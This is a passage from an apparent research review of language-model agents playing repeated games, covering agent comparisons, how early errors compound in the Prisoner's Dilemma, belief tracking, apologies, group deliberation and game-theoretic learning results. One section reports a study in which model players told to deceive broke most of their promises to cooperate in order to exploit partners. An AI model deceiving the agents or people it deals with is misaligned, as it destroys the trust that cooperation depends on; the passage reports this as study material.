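| Suspicion-Agent | 0.717 | 0.222 | 2.247 | 25,000–123,000 |
| ReTA | 0.383 | 0.286 | 0.800 | 49,000–109,000 |
| EMO | 0.319 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 61,000–152,000 |
| Plain model | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 | 1,800–3,300 |
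| Model with equilibrium advice only | 0.953 | 0.394 | 1.411 | 2,700–6,300 |
| Model with soft belief only | 0.928 | 0.200 | 2.050 | 3,900–9,200 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 0.914 | 0.367 | 1.081 | None |
| Strategist | 0.964 | 0.294 | 0.031 | None |

SAGE had the highest average in Leduc Hold'em and Liar's Dice, while Hypothetical Minds had the highest in Goofspiel. Modelling the opponent mattered most in Goofspiel, where both agents earned more than twice as much as the near-equilibrium program. That program is hard to beat but doesn't exploit an opponent's habits. Without the soft belief, SAGE scored 0.97 fewer points per game in Goofspiel, compared with 0.13 fewer in Leduc Hold'em and 0.06 fewer in Liar's Dice.

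In Leduc Hold'em, SAGE depended more on the quality of the equilibrium advice. When that advice came from a much less accurate strategy, SAGE's average fell from 1.139 to 0.825, barely above the plain model's 0.778.

Removing the counterfactual hypotheses lowered performance by only 0.03 in Leduc Hold'em and 0.08 in Liar's Dice, but by 0.27 in Goofspiel.

SAGE also played 60 games directly against each of the other agents. It beat the plain model in all three games, but its other results were mixed.

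| SAGE's average payoff against | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical Minds | −1.650 | 0.000 | +1.383 |
| Suspicion-Agent | −0.250 | +0.367 | +2.647 |
| EMO | +0.083 | −0.433 | +1.350 |
| Model with equilibrium advice only | −2.967 | +0.167 | −0.100 |
| Near-equilibrium program | +0.500 | −0.133 | −0.033 |

SAGE did worst in Leduc Hold'em against a language model that received only the equilibrium advice, winning just 8% of games. SAGE consistently classed this opponent as a maniac, so it may have been trying to exploit habits that the opponent did not have. An agent has to depart from the equilibrium strategy to exploit an opponent, and it can lose heavily if it has misread that opponent.

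### Which agents can the comparison rank?

The differences in token use are far too large to be chance. In Goofspiel, Hypothetical Minds used about 41 times as many tokens as SAGE, although it made fewer than three times as many calls. About 95% of its tokens went on the history of play, so a shorter record might greatly reduce the total. SAGE's total excludes calculating the equilibrium strategy, which a designer has to do only once for each game.

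The payoffs of the leading agents are much closer. In Liar's Dice, SAGE's lead over Hypothetical Minds and Agent-Pro amounts to four more wins in 360 games. In Goofspiel, Hypothetical Minds led SAGE by less than a tenth of a point per game, though the margin in a single game can reach 13 points.

Luck can move a 60-game average in Leduc Hold'em by about half a chip per hand. SAGE averaged that much against the near-equilibrium program, although no agent could expect to win more than a few hundredths of a chip per hand from it over both seats. Averages over 360 games should vary less, by perhaps 0.2 chips, but that is still about as large as SAGE's lead over Strategist.

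Some of the published scores also look inconsistent. A win in Liar's Dice is worth +1 and a loss −1, so an agent's win rate determines its average payoff. The figures for eight agents fit this rule, but those for Suspicion-Agent, ReTA and EMO don't. EMO won 70% of its games, which should give an average payoff of +0.40, but the reported average is +0.011. Perhaps the win rates leave out games that an agent failed to finish, but Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

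The test against fixed styles also favoured SAGE, because the six types in its belief were the same six styles it faced, while Hypothetical Minds had to work out each style for itself. SAGE's advantage was similar to GPT-4o's in the earlier Rock-Paper-Scissors experiments, where GPT-4o improved greatly when it received a list containing the opponent's true rule. In the direct matches, where SAGE lacked this advantage, Hypothetical Minds won in Leduc Hold'em, tied in Liar's Dice and lost in Goofspiel. EMO was at a disadvantage because its designers built it to track several players at once.

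The ranking might also change with a model that reasons before answering. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, reasoning made DeepSeek-V4-Flash much better at predicting moves. Chen and colleagues turned reasoning off, so some of their agents may have improved mainly by making up for the missing reasoning.

The comparison shows that SAGE can match or beat more expensive agents in small games when it has a good equilibrium strategy and a suitable list of opponent types. It doesn't show whether SAGE or Hypothetical Minds plays better, and it left out the Reflective Hypothetical Mind and the negotiation agent. It also doesn't show how agents would rank in games where both players could gain by cooperating, because in all three games one player's gain is the other's loss. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, SAGE's equilibrium advice would be to defect in every round,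 even against tit-for-tat.

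## How do early errors persist and compound?

A mistake in the second round of a repeated game can still lower an agent's score in the twentieth, for three reasons. If a task succeeds only when every step is right, small chances of error compound across steps, even though no mistake causes another. An error can also lead to more errors, because in later rounds the agent reads its own earlier bad moves and draws the wrong conclusions from them. Finally, the opponent can make the damage permanent, as grim trigger does by defecting forever after a single defection.

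### When small errors multiply

The clearest measurements of multiplying errors come from a guessing game in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026), which two copies of the same language model play cooperatively. The questioner sees the opening paragraphs of *N* Wikipedia articles and must identify which one is the target. The answerer sees only the target and replies yes or no. The questioner gets exactly log₂ *N* questions (two for 4 articles, ten for 1,024), which is just enough if every question halves the remaining candidates. If the answerer wrongly says no, the questioner rules out the target and has no way of noticing.

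Six models from 2026 played 408 games. Claude Opus 5 won only 28 of its 68 games, largely because it often answered "No" about things the paragraph plainly stated, so Potash left it out of the main analysis. The other five models together won 95% of games with 4 paragraphs and 55% with 1,024. If a model gets through each round with probability *p*, and the rounds are independent, it should win with probability

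*p*^(log₂ *N*).

Potash estimates *p* at 0.928, which gives a win rate of about 47% over ten rounds, compared with the observed 55%. The published curve is closer, at 56%, because its regression also multiplies the formula by a constant of roughly 1.17. Without that constant, the win rates imply a *p* of 0.97 or 0.98 for games with up to 32 paragraphs and about 0.95 or slightly less for larger games. Rounds may therefore fail more often in larger games, although lucky guesses also help more when there are few paragraphs.

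The paper contradicts itself on whether the rounds are independent. Its abstract reports a test in which failing one round did not make failing the next more likely, but a later passage says nobody tested this. In any case, a long chain needs very reliable steps. To have a 50% chance of success, a model must get each step right 93.3% of the time over ten steps and 98.6% of the time over fifty.

Errors do less damage in most repeated games, because scores add up across rounds. An agent that makes a random mistake in 7% of rounds against an opponent that always plays Rock loses about 7% of its possible wins, however long the game is. Errors compound only when the agent needs an unbroken run, such as ten rounds of cooperation with an opponent playing grim trigger. Similarly, the agent in Hypothetical Minds validates a hypothesis only after four correct predictions in a row. A hypothesis that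 is right 92.8% of the time gets its first four predictions right in only 74% of cases.

### What one defection costs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the damage from a mistake depends on what both players do next. Several of the experiments below give each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table shows how many points a single unplanned defection loses over 30 rounds, compared with cooperating throughout.

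| Opponent | What the agent does next | Defection in round 1 | Defection in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Returns to cooperation | Gains 2 | Gains 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | Returns to cooperation at once | Loses 1 | Loses 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Keeps defecting | Loses 56 | Loses 28 |
| Grim trigger | Keeps defecting | Loses 56 | Loses 28 |

We cannot tell from a low score alone whether an agent failed to recover from a mistake or had no chance to. An agent that keeps defecting after a mistake loses 56 points against both tit-for-tat and grim trigger. It could have avoided 55 of those points against tit-for-tat, but it could not have done better against grim trigger once it had made the mistake.

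### How tit-for-tat comes to look like always defect

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed a model's reasoning sentence by sentence to see where it goes wrong. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons in writing before it answers and whose internal activity researchers can inspect. It played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five programs: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random choice. The prompt listed the payoffs and at most the last ten rounds, and said the game had a 70% chance of continuing, but did not name the game or the opponent's type.

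The researchers split each round's reasoning into sentences. After every sentence, they cut the reasoning short and had the model answer two multiple-choice questions, one about which of the five types it was facing and one about whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability of each answer to track the model's belief and intended action through the round.

| Opponent | Correct type, before reasoning | Correct type, after | Best action, before | Best action, after |
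|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning made the model much more likely to choose the best action against four of the opponents, but half as likely to do so against tit-for-tat. The model recognised tit-for-tat about as often after reasoning as before, but became far more likely to defect.

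The 88% for grim trigger overstates how well the model played. Once grim trigger has started punishing, defecting is the best reply, so every later defection counts as a good move. A model that defects in all 30 rounds makes only one mistake by this measure, but scores 34 points when it could have scored 90. The tested model's average probability of defecting was already 63% in the first ten rounds against grim trigger.

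Against tit-for-tat, the model's own moves produced misleading evidence, as in the loop of mutual defection that Liu and colleagues describe. Each time the model defected, tit-for-tat copied the move and so looked more like a player that always defects, against which the model should defect too. On average, the probability the model assigned to tit-for-tat fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while the model's probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. Against always-cooperate, the probability it assigned to the correct type rose from 65% to 100%.

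The model could see only the moves from earlier rounds, not its reasoning, so a wrong belief could persist only if the model formed it again each time from a record the belief had helped create. GPT-4 also had only a record of moves and scores when it kept retaliating against a player that had defected once. Scaffolds that store hypotheses and reflections give errors another way to persist, although Liu and colleagues present their reflective agent as a way to stop early errors from growing.

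### Abandoning the right answer

In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended in a wrong belief, the model had held the correct belief earlier in its reasoning. In round ten of one game, the probability of tit-for-tat twice rose close to 100% and fell back. It returned to 100% around sentence 50 and stayed there until sentence 67, when the model revisited one of its own earlier defections. Eight sentences later, the probability was close to zero and the model was moving toward defection.

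The 94.6% figure is striking but needs a comparison. The model named tit-for-tat in about half of these rounds before it began reasoning, and its belief often swung widely afterwards, so it would reach the right answer at some point in most rounds. A useful comparison would be the share of rounds that ended correctly in which the model had earlier held a wrong answer.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the failure as premature commitment. This fits the model's behavior across rounds, since it expressed less confusion as the game went on, whether or not it was right. It fits less well within a round, because the model's belief about tit-for-tat typically settled 88% of the way through its reasoning, compared with 29% for always-defect. In the ambiguous games, the model spent about half of its reasoning on long reviews of the history and reached its conclusion about the opponent late.

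The written reasoning seems to have affected the choice. Changes in belief predicted later changes in intended action better than the reverse, and deleting an important sentence changed what the model was likely to write afterwards. The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is close to producing. In round 17 of one tit-for-tat game, words such as "exploit" appeared in the lens's output 605 tokens before the model wrote anything about being exploited. The model then rejected its early guess that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat, and defected. This exploitation-related activity may have contributed to the decision, but the researchers did not suppress it to see whether the decision changed.

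### When the evidence is missing

Some of these wrong beliefs come from missing evidence rather than faulty inference. If the model defected in round one and both players defected from then on, by round twelve the ten-round window shows only mutual defection. Always-defect, tit-for-tat and a triggered grim trigger would all have produced this record. Tit-for-tat's cooperation in round one would rule out always-defect, but that round is no longer in the window. A perfect reasoner could not tell the three apart, so giving tit-for-tat a probability of 43% would be reasonable.

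This uncertainty does not justify continuing to defect. The model could instead cooperate for two rounds and go back to defecting if the opponent hasn't cooperated by then. With a 70% chance of each further round, this plan earns 7 points on average against tit-for-tat and about 1.6 against a player that always defects. Defecting throughout earns 3.3 against either. The plan therefore scores higher on average than constant defection if the chance that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat is above about 32%.

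The model's average belief was above this, but the average combines games in which it was confident the opponent was playing tit-for-tat with games in which it had almost ruled that out. In some rounds the model may have needed better inference, while in others it needed to recognize that an experiment was worth the possible loss of points. A longer window would help only with inference.

These results all come from one fairly small model. Stronger models might track the history better, but with the same window they would lack the same evidence.

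### Accidents, with and without messages

A *tremble*, an accidental move, is a good test of recovery because neither player chose it. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, play a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A program reversed each player's intended move 10% of the time, for an average of six accidental moves per game. In half of the games, the players could send each other one sentence per round.

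The researchers told some players to maximise their payoff (the neutral instruction), others to be benevolent and others to deceive. They ran 15 games for each pairing, with and without messages. After a round of mutual defection, neutral players returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.05 to 0.14 and 0.18 to 0.27, do not overlap.

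If the chance of trying cooperation again were the same in every round, a player would take about 11 rounds on average to do so without messages and between four and five with them. Both players must return to restore mutual cooperation. If two neutral players decided independently, both would return in the same round less than 1% of the time without messages and about 5% with them. Messages can also help the players return together. In one game, after both players defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

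The rate without messages may be even worse than it looks. If the researchers counted the moves players made rather than the moves they intended, a player that always meant to defect would still appear to return to cooperation 10% of the time by accident.

The prompt warned that either player might occasionally take an unintended action. A similar warning had led GPT-4 to forgive a program that never retaliates. Here, two copies of Gemma could keep retaliating against each other, and the warning did not bring silent players back to cooperation. In one silent game, cooperation broke down after a player deliberately defected in round six to probe its opponent. The two then returned to cooperation at different times, each punishing the other's last defection, and ended in unbroken mutual defection.

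Messages help only if they carry information. Neutral players broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, while players told to deceive broke 84%. The deceptive players promised to cooperate in 89% of the rounds where they defected and 75% of the rounds where they cooperated, so their partners could learn almost nothing from a promise. Accepting an apology from a deceptive player mainly gives that player another chance to exploit its partner.

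### A planted betrayal

Trembles arrive at random, so the effect of any one is hard to follow. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) instead deliberately introduced a betrayal into a *Cournot game*, where two firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the profit on each unit. In their version, a firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns *x*(15 − *x* − *y*). In the stage game's equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and earns 25. If each produces only 3.75, each earns about 28.

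Two agents running on Gemini Pro reached an output of 3.75 each by round five. In round six, the researchers set the opponent's output to 5.625, which is the most profitable reply to 3.75. They report that the agent retaliated by producing 5. In round seven, they cut the opponent's output to 2.5, well below its cooperative share, and the agent went back to 3.75.

The agent retaliated slightly more harshly than the most profitable reply to 5.625, which is about 4.7, but it stopped as soon as the opponent made a generous concession. Yao and colleagues interpret this as punishment that serves to restore cooperation.

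Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of one error, but the researchers report no repeated trials and no matching game without the betrayal. Because the concession came immediately, the result doesn't show how long the agent would have retaliated otherwise. The opponent made the error, so the experiment tests whether the agent forgives, not whether it can recover from its own mistake. In a related game, the prompt included instructions to match cooperation and punish exploitation. If the Cournot agents had similar instructions, they may simply have followed them.

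### Apologies

An apology for defecting repairs little unless the player who apologised then cooperates. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Apology to Action* with four recent models, each paired with a copy of itself. The researchers told both players how the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma had supposedly gone. Each player decided whether to apologise, read the other's decision and message, and then chose its next move. The table shows how often each player cooperated after the first player apologised.

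| Model | After the first player defected alone: first player | Its opponent | After both defected: first player | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always left mutual defection at the first opportunity, whereas Gemma did so only 9% or 22% of the time. This suggests that newer models are better at leaving it. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini had at most two rounds of history, all invented by the researchers, rather than a long record of mutual defection like the one that misled the DeepSeek model.

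The effect of the apologies is less clear. After its own defection, Claude cooperated more often when it apologised than when it didn't (73% against 41%). After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49% against 94%). The models chose whether to apologise, so whatever led a model to apologise may also have affected whether it cooperated. The study had no baseline condition in which models couldn't apologise.

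In a second experiment, a player could also compensate its opponent by taking on some of the opponent's penalty points. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini defected alone and then compensated its opponent, mutual cooperation followed. It did not follow when Claude or Mistral did the same. Again, the players chose whether to compensate.

Mistral's results hint that earlier cooperation makes repair easier. When the prompt described only a round in which Mistral's opponent had defected against it, both players apologised and then defected in all 30 trials. When the prompt also described the round before, they reached mutual cooperation in 103 of 480 trials, almost always because that earlier round had been cooperative. If this holds more widely, a short memory could make recovery harder by removing the evidence that cooperation once worked.

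### Losing the record

Forgetting could also help if a record of mutual defection keeps an agent defecting. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this with two OpenAI models and two Google models. Each game lasted 20 rounds against a program that always defected. At round 14, the researchers removed the opponent's defections from the history, cut the history to the last three or last seven rounds, or left it unchanged.

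| Change to the history | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.4 |
| Opponent's defections removed | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.1 |
| Last three rounds only | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.4 |
| Last seven rounds only | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.0 |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that losing the history deepened the collapse of cooperation. Their control group does not support this, because cooperation fell by about as much when the history was unaltered. The 3,840 "match records" are individual rounds from 48 games for each version of the history, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

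They also found that cooperation fell by 8.3 points when the agents wrote reflections and by 2.7 points when they did not. They think an agent's written reasons keep it defecting even after the evidence is gone. An error could plausibly persist this way, since the reflections stayed in the prompt when the history was cut. But the gap was nearly as large in the control group. Defecting is also the best reply to a player that always defects, so the agents with reflections were moving toward better play.

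The experiment needs a different opponent, such as tit-for-tat. Deleting a long run of mutual defection might free the agent to cooperate again, and tit-for-tat would then cooperate in the next round. Deleting the reflections and the moves separately could also show which of them keeps the agent defecting.

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, found that agents without memory reached the equilibrium less often in a Prisoner's Dilemma of three to six rounds. But their agents had instructions to aim for the equilibrium, which in this game meant defecting. Memory helped them follow those instructions, so the result provides little evidence about recovery from mistakes.

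### Errors in group deliberation

An error can also persist without retaliation. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of language models that discuss a question over several rounds before giving one answer, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The agents shared a goal, since their tasks were programming problems and questions in areas such as medicine, finance and ethics. The researchers used a language model to label what went wrong in 3,211 failed discussions and checked a sample of the labels against human judgments.

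In the first round, most errors were individual agents' mistakes in reasoning or interpretation. Many of the group failures appeared in round two, when the agents first saw one another's answers and some settled on a wrong one. In later rounds, the agents more often failed to correct earlier errors.

Successful discussions were not free of errors. Of 500 that ended correctly, 91% contained at least one.

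| Problem | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Failure to recover or correct | 37% | 94% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong interpretation that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Part of this contrast is true by definition, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct it. The equal rates of faulty reasoning are more informative, because they suggest that the groups differed more in what happened after a mistake than in how often someone made one.

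The first majority was also hard to overturn. When most agents started with a wrong answer, the group ended with a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. When most started with the right one, the group abandoned it about 9% of the time. More rounds of discussion therefore don't reliably remove an early error, and once the agents agree, there may be nobody left to question it. Each agent's agreement seems to give the others a reason to keep agreeing, much as each player's defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the other a reason to keep defecting.

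### An experiment that would isolate compounding

None of these studies measures how much one error adds to later errors. They do not plant the same error in otherwise identical games, a test also missing from the work on the Reflective Hypothetical Mind. A payoff gap that opens in the first round may only show that one agent is weaker.

1. Let the agent and its opponent cooperate up to round *t* − 1, and save the complete state, including any notes the agent has written.
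2. Continue the game many times from this state. In half of the runs, have a program replace the agent's next move with a defection. Leave the other half alone.
3. Follow both groups for the same number of rounds, so that an early error doesn't look worse simply because more of the game remains.

The main measure would be the difference in mistakes *k* rounds later:

*D*(*k*) = P(mistake in round *t* + *k*, with the planted error) − P(mistake in round *t* + *k*, without it).

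An error here is a move that lowers the agent's expected total payoff from that point on. Defecting against a grim-trigger opponent that has already been triggered does not count, because the agent can no longer do better. If errors are independent, *D*(*k*) is zero for every later round. If it starts above zero and falls, the agent is recovering, and if it grows, errors are compounding.

Recovery time could be the number of rounds until both players have cooperated three times in a row. Some runs will never recover, so averaging only those that do would be misleading. The researchers should report the share of runs that have recovered by each round.

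Two further versions would separate the effect of the agent's own record from that of the opponent's reaction.

| | Opponent reacts to the planted defection | Opponent reacts as if the agent had cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's record shows the defection** | Both effects together | Effect of the agent's record alone |
| **Agent's record shows cooperation** | Effect of the opponent's reaction alone | No planted error |

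If the defection is hidden from the agent, tit-for-tat's reply will look like an unprovoked attack. A version that tells the agent its move was an accident would show how much this matters. Running the experiment against three opponents would cover different responses to an error: always-cooperate ignores it, tit-for-tat defects once in reply, and grim trigger defects in every later round.

Researchers could test reflection by starting a plain model and an agent with a scaffold from the same history and planting the same defection. They would need far more than the five runs per opponent that Liu and colleagues used. Detecting even a difference as large as 9% versus 22% with 80% probability takes about 120 runs in each group.

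## When does learning about an opponent lead to stable play?

Most of the opponents described so far have been programs with fixed rules. When two learning agents meet, each has to predict a player whose behaviour is changing, partly in response to its own moves. Economists usually call such play stable when it comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, where neither player could gain by switching strategies alone. Stable play can still be bad for both players, since constant defection is an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

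### Two learners who each take the other to be fixed

In this example, two players each choose Heads or Tails. Both gain a point if they match and lose a point if they don't. Both use fictitious play, responding to the frequencies of the other's past moves. Their starting counts, which represent their beliefs before the game, differ slightly.

| Round | Player 1's count of player 2's moves (Heads, Tails) | Player 1 plays | Player 2's count of player 1's moves (Heads, Tails) | Player 2 plays |
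|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.5 | Tails | 1.5, 1 | Heads |
| 2 | 2, 1.5 | Heads | 1.5, 2 | Tails |
| 3 | 2, 2.5 | Tails | 2.5, 2 | Heads |
| 4 | 3, 2.5 | Heads | 2.5, 3 | Tails |

The players never match, because each switches to the other's last move at the same time. After 100 rounds, each puts the chance of Heads at about 50% and expects to break even, yet each has lost 100 points. Their estimates of the frequencies are accurate, but each wrongly assumes that the other's moves don't depend on the history. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) notes that fictitious play can produce cycles that are obvious to an outsider but that the players fail to detect. The random noise in smooth fictitious play would probably break this cycle.

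### A grain of truth

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that learning leads to stable play under certain conditions. Each player starts with a probability for every strategy the opponent might be using, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and always plays the strategy with the highest expected total payoff. Each player's beliefs must also be compatible with the strategies actually in use. The simplest way to meet this condition is for each player to start by giving the opponent's real strategy a probability above zero, which is known as a *grain of truth*. The players' predictions then become accurate, and play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

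The starting probability can be very small. Suppose an agent gives tit-for-tat a 1% chance and thinks the opponent is otherwise choosing at random between two actions. If the opponent really is playing tit-for-tat, every round doubles the odds of tit-for-tat, so its probability rises to 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten. If the agent had started at 0%, it would have stayed there, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

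A "strategy" here is a rule for responding to every possible history, so it can describe a player who learns. An opponent that uses fictitious play changes its moves as the game goes on, but its rule for changing them stays the same. The players in the table above failed because neither considered a rule of this kind.

The players need to predict only what actually happens. Imagine two players who always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each believes that the other is playing grim trigger. Both are wrong, since either could defect without punishment, but neither ever finds out. Their predictions are correct in every round, and their moves are the same as in the equilibrium where both actually play grim trigger. The theorem guarantees only this kind of stability, in which the players make equilibrium moves but may have false beliefs about what would happen if they made other moves.

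### Why both players can't easily have it

The condition is harder to meet than it looks because each player chooses a best response to its own beliefs. Each player's beliefs must therefore allow for the other's entire way of learning and responding.

A player can't solve this by considering every possible strategy. For any method of predicting the next move, there is an opponent that does the opposite of what it predicts, for instance by playing Tails whenever the method gives Heads a better than even chance. Each player therefore has to consider only some of the strategies its opponent could use. Nachbar illustrates the difficulty with Matching Pennies, in which player 1 wins if the two coins match and player 2 wins if they don't. Each player thinks the other always plays Heads, always plays Tails or chooses at random.

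With these beliefs, each player needs to see only one move to decide what to do. If the opponent opens with Heads, it can't be a player that always plays Tails, so player 1 should play Heads from then on and player 2 should play Tails. Suppose both open with Heads. From round two, player 1 plays Heads and player 2 plays Tails, so player 1 loses every round. Player 1 has now seen both Heads and Tails, so it concludes that player 2 is choosing at random. Every move is equally good against a random opponent, so player 1 has no reason to stop playing Heads.

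Neither player uses any of the three strategies the other considered. Each lets the opponent's first move decide all of its own later moves, a more complicated rule than any of the three. Adding this rule to the strategies considered would not help, because the best response to the larger set would be even more complicated.

The published version, Nachbar (1997), proves that this happens in many repeated games. If the sets of strategies that players consider are broad and don't favour a particular outcome, each player chooses a strategy that the other had ruled out. The sets might contain, for example, every strategy that remembers at most ten rounds, or every strategy that a short program can carry out. The result covers Matching Pennies, Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Battle of the Sexes, however patient the players are. It doesn't cover games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player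 has an action (defecting) that is always at least as good as the alternatives in a single round. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives a more general version.

Nachbar claims only that caution and good reasoning don't guarantee successful learning in these games, not that learning will fail. To guarantee success, the players' beliefs must also be compatible to some extent from the start. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) make a related criticism of the grain of truth, which in its general form requires players to agree in advance on which events are possible. Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of predicting*, go further and show that in certain simple games of incomplete information, rational players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, and almost never come close to equilibrium.

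### Learning only what will happen

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that Nachbar requires players to learn more than they need to. In one of its examples, both players earn 2 points if player 1 chooses H and player 2 chooses T, 1 point if they do the reverse, and nothing if their choices match. Under Nachbar's requirement, a player 1 who always chooses H must be able to learn that player 2 always chooses H too. But this player 2 earns nothing and could earn 2 points by switching to T. A self-interested opponent that is also learning would not keep choosing H, so player 1 doesn't need to be able to learn that behavior.

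Norman therefore requires players to predict only the play that their own near-optimal strategies produce. If they can, play eventually comes close to an equilibrium. Norman shows that these conditions can hold in coordination games when players know the limit of each other's memory and start by giving equal weight to every strategy within it. If they didn't know the limit, the opponent could always do something new much later in the game. The proof shows that suitable strategies exist, but not that any two sensible learners would find them.

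The conflict between predicting and playing well remains in a smaller class of games, which Norman calls MM\*. To find out whether a game belongs to it, one compares two numbers for each player:

- Φ\* is the most a player can get by committing to one action when the opponent then plays its own best response. If the opponent has several best responses, one assumes the worst for the player.
- φ, the *minmax* payoff, is the lowest average to which the opponent can hold a player who responds as well as possible.

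A game is in the class if Φ\* is less than φ for every player. The table applies this test to the four games that Liu and colleagues used.

| Game | Φ\* | φ | In the excluded class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 2 | No |
| Battle of the Sexes | 10 | 4.1 | No |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| Colonel Blotto, six troops | −1 | 0 | Yes |

In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who commits to its favourite option gets a payoff of 10, because the other player does best by going along. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, any fixed move loses to its best response, as does any fixed division of six troops in Colonel Blotto. A player in such games has to be unpredictable, so if its opponent learns to predict its moves, it has to change them, and what the opponent learned no longer holds. Norman's negative result for this whole class of games applies when players care little enough about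 later rounds. It applies at any level of patience if the near-optimal strategies randomise over every action.

### Sampling a hypothesis and responding to it

These theorems assume that players always choose the best response to their beliefs. But language models choose their words partly at random, and their actions often don't match the probabilities they state. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends the theory to less consistent agents. Such an agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent at random, weighted by how likely it considers each one, and plays the best response to that hypothesis for the rest of the game. Kang calls this *posterior-sampling best response*.

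An agent that considers tit-for-tat 70% likely and always-defect 30% likely would plan against tit-for-tat seven times out of ten and against always-defect the other three. This can cost it points compared with the best response to its beliefs as a whole. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and *pₖ* is the probability of hypothesis *k*, the expected loss is at most

1 − Σ *pₖ*²,

which is the chance that two independent draws produce different hypotheses. The limit is 0.42 for the agent above, 0.095 if its beliefs are split 95% to 5%, and 0.02 if they are split 99% to 1%. The randomness therefore matters less as the agent becomes more certain.

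Kang proves that play eventually comes as close as one likes to an equilibrium of the remaining game if:

- each agent has a finite list of hypotheses that includes the opponent's true strategy;
- the evidence eventually rules out every hypothesis on the list that would change what any of the agent's plans is worth;
- every agent uses the sampling rule and carries out the plans it selects;
- the game is outside the MM\* class, which rules out Rock-Paper-Scissors.

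The theorem sets no deadline, so it doesn't show that ten or even 200 rounds are enough.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent's list includes the opponent's actual strategy. Kang points out that even a learning opponent has one fixed rule that turns histories into moves. But if the opponent also samples and responds, that rule is its whole procedure, which would have to be on the agent's list. The lists in Kang's experiments contain only simple strategies that never randomise. Kang justifies the assumption for these lists by noting that a single wrong prediction eliminates a hypothesis, but eliminating false hypotheses doesn't put the true one on the list. Nachbar's problem also applies, because responding to a list of simple strategies tends to produce a strategy that isn't on it. The agents may avoid this problem if both soon settle on a plan that is on the list.

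The assumption about evidence also fails for some ordinary lists of strategies. For example, tit-for-tat and grim trigger look the same as long as both players cooperate. This does no harm if the agent is patient, because it should cooperate with both. If always-cooperate is also on the list, the sampling rule has an advantage over the scoring rule in Hypothetical Minds, which gives the agent no reason to experiment. The sampling agent will eventually draw always-cooperate, defect, and observe the opponent's response. It can then restore cooperation with tit-for-tat, but grim trigger will never cooperate again.

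### Predicting only the next move

Kang also analyses agents that predict the opponent's next move and choose the action with the highest payoff against it in that round. This is an idealised version of social chain-of-thought prompting. If all players do this without randomising and learn to predict the path of play, they eventually play an equilibrium of the *stage game* in every round.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium of the stage game is mutual defection. These agents never consider how their move affects later rounds, so better prediction makes them more certain to defect. In the Battle of the Sexes, the result guarantees that the players will coordinate. They might take turns between the two options or choose the same one forever, since both are equilibria of the stage game.

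### The test with Qwen

To test these predictions, Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, play each other under three decision rules. In the first, the model chose its action directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move before choosing. In the third, it named one strategy the opponent might be using, chosen from a list, and a program simulated several plans against that strategy and picked the best.

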